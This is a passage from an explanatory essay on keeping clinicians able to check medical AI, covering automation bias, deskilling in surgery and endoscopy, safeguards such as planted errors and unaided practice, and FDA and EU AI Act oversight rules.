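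The cutting current could flow only if five conditions were met: the software's request was strong enough, it occurred twice in a row, the jaws of the cutting instrument were closed, someone had armed the system, and an operator's safety switch permitted it. These conditions can prevent a burn from a stray command or an open instrument, but they don't include an automatic check that the tissue between the jaws is the appendix. The surgeon still had to check that. None of the three successful operations needed a takeover, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly the surgeon could have intervened.

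For now, automation seems justified for steps that the surgeon can check in advance, such as cutting bone, or easily reverse, such as moving the camera. For cutting soft tissue, it would be safer for the robot to stop before each irreversible action and wait for the surgeon to confirm the target. She could then decide while the instrument was stationary, instead of having to react before it cut. This would slow the operation, and after hundreds of correct cuts she might start confirming without looking.

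### Open surgery as the fallback

Taking over also requires the skill to finish the operation. Surgeons have faced this problem before, without AI. They once removed gallbladders through a large incision, and every trainee learned to do it that way. After keyhole surgery became standard in the 1990s, trainees had far fewer chances to practise the open operation. Yet surgeons still had to switch to it, which they call a conversion, when bleeding or scar tissue made keyhole surgery too dangerous.

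Older surgeons may have lost some of their skill in open surgery, and younger ones may never have acquired it. The cases they convert from keyhole to open surgery are also unusually difficult, because a straightforward gallbladder removal rarely needs a large incision. Bainbridge described the same problem among operators of automated systems.

One reply is that surgeons now need to convert to open surgery less often because they have become better at keyhole surgery and have better instruments. Records of 3,239 robotic operations at nine European centres include 147 conversions, or 4.5%. At that rate, a surgeon who does 200 operations a year would convert nine times, and one who does 50 would convert about twice. Patients who avoid a large incision may also have less pain and recover sooner, so keyhole surgery could be worthwhile despite surgeons' weaker open skills.

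Whether the reply succeeds depends on how much more dangerous each conversion becomes. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 operations once needed conversion and 10% of those led to a serious complication, for a total of ten complications. If only 40 now need conversion but 25% of those lead to a serious complication, the total is still ten. It would fall only if the risk per conversion were below 25%.

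However, a higher complication rate wouldn't prove that surgeons had lost skill. If they now complete the moderately difficult operations by keyhole surgery, the operations they still convert to open surgery will be the hardest ones, which would have more complications even for the most skilled surgeons. A fairer test would have surgeons who trained before and after the change perform the same open operation on a simulator or a donated body.

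A hospital can rely on a few experts for some conversions to open surgery, but not for all. When scar tissue hides the anatomy, the surgeon can often pause and call a colleague with more experience of open surgery. When an artery is bleeding heavily, she may have to open the abdomen herself within minutes, so every surgeon who operates without such a colleague nearby needs the skill too.

Robots that carry out whole steps would add to this problem. The surgeon might first have to take over by hand with the keyhole instruments, as happened with the fourth rabbit, and then convert to open surgery if that failed. If the robot did all the routine operations, she would have had little recent practice at either.

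## Working practices and rules that keep clinicians able to check

To check an AI's work, a clinician needs to form her own view of the case and have enough skill for that view to be useful. Six measures might help, each aimed at a different failure.

| Measure | Failure it targets | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's | The clinician never forms a view of her own | Time on every case |
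| Giving a reason for accepting the AI's output | She accepts it without examining the case | More typing, and stock answers |
| Explanations and uncertainty displays | She trusts the AI as much when it is wrong as when it is right | Reading time, and false reassurance |
| Planted AI errors | Her attention fades because real errors are rare | Reading time, and less trust in good advice |
| Regular unaided cases | She loses the skill to work alone | Some patients lose the AI's help |
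| Simulated AI failure | She copes badly when the AI fails | Hours away from patients |

### Judgements and reasons on record

Software can hide its output until the clinician has entered a rating or a provisional diagnosis. Nineteen veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI in an experiment published in 2022. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

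Recording a judgement first therefore protects against wrong advice but loses the benefit of some good advice. As the earlier mammogram example showed, that can do more harm than good when the software misses few cancers. The measure makes most sense where the software misses a lot or clinicians follow it too readily.

If a radiologist reads 100 X-rays a day and spends 15 seconds on each recording her own answer before she sees the AI's, she loses 25 minutes. She could also type "normal" every time to unlock the AI's output, though a hospital can detect this by comparing her first answers with her final reports. People may also dislike having to answer first. In a 2021 experiment, 199 members of the public did a nutrition task with AI advice. Designs that forced them to think, such as making them decide before they saw the advice, reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but participants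 gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

Drug-alert systems often ask doctors to justify overriding a warning, which makes accepting it easier. A hospital could reverse this by asking a radiologist who accepts an AI's mark to name the feature that convinced her. The closest evidence is a 2000 experiment in a simulated cockpit, where students who expected to have to justify their overall performance or accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors. They weren't clinicians, though, and expecting an interview is a stronger incentive than filling in a box. A radiologist who has to give a reason 100 times a day will probably paste the same sentence. Asking only when her final answer differs from her first would take less time and would cover the cases where the AI may have changed her mind.

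### Explanations that don't protect

An explanation should let the clinician see when the AI's reasoning is bad. A 2023 experiment published in JAMA tested this with 457 American hospital clinicians, who diagnosed written cases of acute respiratory failure that included chest X-rays. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate AI raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with explanations that highlighted parts of the image. A deliberately biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with explanations. The explanations did not significantly reduce the drop in accuracy, even though they could highlight areas irrelevant to the diagnosis.

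Explanations can also make wrong advice more persuasive. In a 2021 experiment, members of the public were more likely to accept an AI's answer when it came with an explanation, whether or not the answer was correct. In another study that year, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. When a wrong recommendation came with a short, easily understood explanation, they did significantly worse than they did on their own. Ong and colleagues warn that too much detail can also create unwarranted trust. They suggest judging an explanation by whether it helps the clinician use the tool properly, rather than by how detailed it is.

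In *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation*, Nord-Bronzyk, Ng and colleagues (2026) suggest that hospitals could sometimes use AI without an explanation of its outputs. Doctors prescribe drugs such as aspirin without fully understanding how they work, and could similarly justify relying on an AI by its results. This is a good reason to allow an unexplained tool, but a clinician using one that is right 95% of the time still can't tell from that figure whether it is right about her patient.

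An uncertainty display shows a clinician which cases to check more closely. Suppose software makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and a clinician who checks every case equally catches 25 of them. The software now labels 100 cases "uncertain", and these contain 30 of the errors. If she catches 80% of the errors in the uncertain cases but only 20% in the rest, she catches 28. If the uncertain cases contained only 15 of the errors, she would catch 19, fewer than with no display. So the display helps only if enough of the errors are in the cases labelled uncertain. In a 2020 experiment where members of the public predicted people's incomes, confidence scores helped them judge when to follow the AI but didn't make their decisions more accurate.

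Tambone and colleagues propose a broader display that would also show the software's assumptions and alternatives. They describe it as a research hypothesis, not a tested solution.

### Planting errors on purpose

Airport security has long used software that projects fictional weapons onto X-rays of real bags to keep screeners alert to rare threats. Screeners learn straight afterwards that the threat was fake. A hospital could similarly add an old X-ray with a known collapsed lung to a radiologist's queue, together with a false "normal" from the AI. Using archived cases is safer than showing wrong output for a current patient.

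If a radiologist reads 200 X-rays a week and one of them is planted as a test, she will see about 50 planted X-rays in a year. If she catches 30 of them, her true catch rate is probably between 46% and 74%. That estimate is precise enough to identify someone who has stopped checking, but not to rank colleagues.

Regularly planting errors might also make her too sceptical of the AI. The hospital could guard against this by including cases where the AI is right about something most radiologists miss, and counting how often she rejects the AI's answer. Researchers have planted errors in several trials with clinicians, including the mammogram and ChatGPT experiments described earlier, but those trials measured automation bias and don't show whether planting errors regularly would reduce it in a working hospital.

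### Ong's proposals and their aviation models

Ong and colleagues argue that skill decay from automation is predictable and reversible, but only if institutions act on it. Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand when the weather is good or the workload is low. Ong and colleagues suggest that clinicians also do a minimum amount of unaided practice, with the results used as a benchmark for both the clinician and the AI.

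The autopilot comparison is weakest on the risk of working without the software. A passenger loses little when a competent pilot flies by hand in clear weather, but a patient whose clinician turns the AI off may lose its benefit. If AI raises adenoma detection by four percentage points, an endoscopist who leaves it off for 100 of her 1,000 patients will find adenomas in about four fewer people. A radiologist can avoid this loss by reading the image alone and then turning the AI on. In colonoscopy, a nurse could watch the software on a second screen and point out anything the endoscopist missed before she moves on.

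It is also uncertain how much unaided practice clinicians need. The Polish endoscopists worked without AI on many days, and their unaided detection still fell, whereas the Japanese endoscopists who alternated between working with and without AI showed no decline. Neither study tested unaided practice as a remedy. The type of practice probably matters too, since the airline pilots in the simulator did worst at navigating without the computer, a skill they never practised. Endoscopists should therefore practise searching for polyps without AI, as well as handling the camera.

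Practising for failures in a simulator is easier to borrow from aviation, because it puts no patient at risk. Ong and colleagues note that the European Union requires pilots to spend 48 hours in simulators every three years. For a department of 20 doctors, that would take 320 hours a year, or about two months of one doctor's time. Some eye surgeons already rehearse a rare complication in which the gel inside the eye escapes, but usually ad hoc.

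Ong and colleagues also suggest unannounced "surprise breaks" from AI during routine work, followed by a discussion of how the clinician coped. A break tests whether she can work alone, but not whether she would notice a wrong answer, because she can see that the AI is off. Drills therefore also need to include an AI that keeps running but gives bad advice. In a 2008 experiment on a simulated industrial process, engineering students who had experienced such failures in training checked the software more thoroughly afterwards, but still not thoroughly enough. Because the participants were students, the result is only a rough guide to clinicians.

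Ong and colleagues would perhaps restrict trainees' use of clinical AI until they have basic competence. This approach transfers well to hospitals that have an archive of solved cases for trainees to practise on, although there is no agreed definition of basic competence.

The last proposal is that clinicians should understand how a tool behaves in practice, including its limits. One of the "golden rules" for pilots is to understand at all times what the automation is doing. If they lose track, they reduce the automation step by step, or switch it off, until they understand the situation again. An anaesthetist can do the same with a machine that adjusts drug doses, because she is beside the patient and can take over. The rule doesn't help with automated X-ray reports, because no clinician is present to notice that they have lost track of what the tool is doing.

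### How many procedures reveal a decline

Ong and colleagues note that nobody can assess deskilling without measuring performance. They cite British screening for diabetic eye disease, which regularly tests its human graders, as one of the few examples of such measurement. They also suggest tracking how often clinicians agree with the AI. Measuring clinicians' performance without the AI takes many cases, but it is better than tracking agreement, which can't show whether clinicians still check the AI's output.

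The earlier estimate that it takes roughly 800 colonoscopies before and 800 after to detect a fall like the Polish one comes from a standard formula. For a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, an 80% chance of detection and a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of unaided colonoscopies needed in each period is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

n = 7.84 × (0.203 + 0.174) / 0.06² ≈ 820

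The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. An endoscopist who does ten unaided colonoscopies a month would need almost seven years to complete one period. By then, a decline could have affected hundreds of patients.

Ten endoscopists who pool their results would need just over eight months per period, but the pooled figure shows only the average change, so a large decline in two people could go unnoticed if the other eight stayed the same. Detecting a three-point fall would take about 3,400 colonoscopies per period, or nearly three years for the group. The hospital also has to collect its baseline before it installs the software and track changes in its patients that could look like a loss of skill.

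Standard test cases are quicker because each one can contain a known polyp. If an endoscopist recognised 80% of polyps in video clips before using AI, the same proportional fall would lower her score to about 63%. Detecting that drop takes roughly 110 clips per test, which she could watch in an afternoon. But people try harder in a test, and clips don't show whether she exposes the whole bowel. Clips therefore seem best for checking individuals, and pooled colonoscopies for checking the department.

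### Hospitals in late 2026

In October 2026, Diaz (2026) reported in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* that hospitals were adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. Dyrda (2026), in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine*, reports that Banner Health, an American hospital system, scrutinises every AI tool before it reaches trainees, and that its president of academic delivery warned that AI may be quietly eroding clinical skills.

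These reports show that hospitals take the problem seriously, but not that their safeguards work. Vetting can keep out a bad product, but a good product can also erode clinicians' skills, and only later measurements would reveal that. AHA's *How to Safely Use AI for Diagnosis* (2026) reports that ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, named the "AI diagnostic dilemma" its top concern for the year. ECRI says AI can support diagnosis but shouldn't replace clinical judgement.

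Some hospital leaders doubt that clinicians can check everything. In *As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge* (Becker's Hospital Review), Michael Pfeffer of Stanford Health Care says a human check is neither feasible nor necessary in every instance. Sri Adusumalli of Penn Medicine says people are "terrible at vigilance" over algorithms and that there are too few people to do it.

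### The FDA's test of independent review

American law uses a clinician's ability to check software to help decide whether the FDA regulates it. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which programs fall outside the legal definition of a medical device. The full text, reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), sets out four criteria, and a program has to meet all of them:

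1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as heart tracings.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing her judgement.
4. It lets her review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

Under the first criterion, most of the tools discussed so far are devices, because software that marks X-rays, mammograms or colonoscopy video is a device however easily a clinician can check it. The fourth criterion matters for programs that work from text and test results. The FDA recommends that makers meet it by describing in plain language how they developed and tested the software, and on which patients. It also recommends that the output point out anything missing or unexpected in the patient's data.

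The FDA also says that clinicians making urgent decisions are unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and that this pressure increases automation bias. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from a few standard measurements can therefore avoid regulation, but one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours can't. The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA still hasn't said when a decision counts as time-critical.

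The test concerns whether the maker intends doctors to be able to check the program's recommendations and gives them the means to do so. A program can pass because it displays its sources clearly, even if a doctor with four minutes per patient never opens them. The experiments on explanations also give reason to doubt that a doctor who does read the stated basis will spot a bad recommendation.

### Oversight duties in the European Union

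The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties on makers and hospitals. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or stop the system. Article 26 requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (quoted in Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, *The EU AI Act*, 2026).

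Under the EU AI Act, AI medical devices count as high-risk if an outside body has to assess them before sale. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* says the May 2026 political agreement on amending the Act settled any doubt about this. The amendments took effect on 27 July and postponed the high-risk duties. According to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL, the duties now apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. They apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses on a separate list, such as credit scoring.

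The amendments also relaxed a duty that applies to AI of every risk level. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), organisations must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. The European Commission may limit parts of the Act where medical device law already gives equal protection, so the duties that apply to hospitals from 2028 could differ from those in the current text.

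Many hospitals will need the extra time. Dennstädt and colleagues cite an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act. They argue that hospitals should start training staff now, because clinicians can't override a system whose limits they don't understand.

### Oversight without time or skill

Article 26 sets no minimum time per case and no test of unaided performance. Suppose a radiologist has four hours to sign 200 drafted reports and needs two minutes to examine each X-ray properly, so she can examine only 120. If she signs the other 80 anyway, nobody has checked the software's work for those patients, even though the hospital has appointed a qualified overseer with the authority to reject any draft.

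This seems unlikely to satisfy a duty to give overseers the support they need. The hospital could give her fewer reports or more colleagues. Or it could admit that the 80 reports are automated, use software certified for that purpose, and audit the results. That would be more honest than having her sign them, and probably safer, because auditors would at least look for errors.

More time won't help if the radiologist lacks the skill to read the X-rays without the software. She might complete a hospital course on AI, get a certificate, and still be unable to recognise a collapsed lung that the software had missed. Proof that a clinician is competent to oversee the software should therefore include a recent test of doing the same task without it, though the Act doesn't explicitly require one.

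Overseeing a system arguably doesn't require checking every case. The Act also requires hospitals to monitor how systems perform, and Pfeffer may be right that some outputs don't need a human check. If so, a hospital could meet its duty with a small team that audits samples and can suspend the software. This reading of the Act is reasonable for automated tools with a narrow task, but the auditors would still need time and the skill to check cases without the software.

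The law should not hold an overworked clinician solely responsible for missing a check she had no time to make. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that an American Medical Association brief gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities for clinical AI. The hospital decides how many reports its clinicians handle and whether they get to practise without AI, so it should be held responsible when a clinician had no realistic chance to check.
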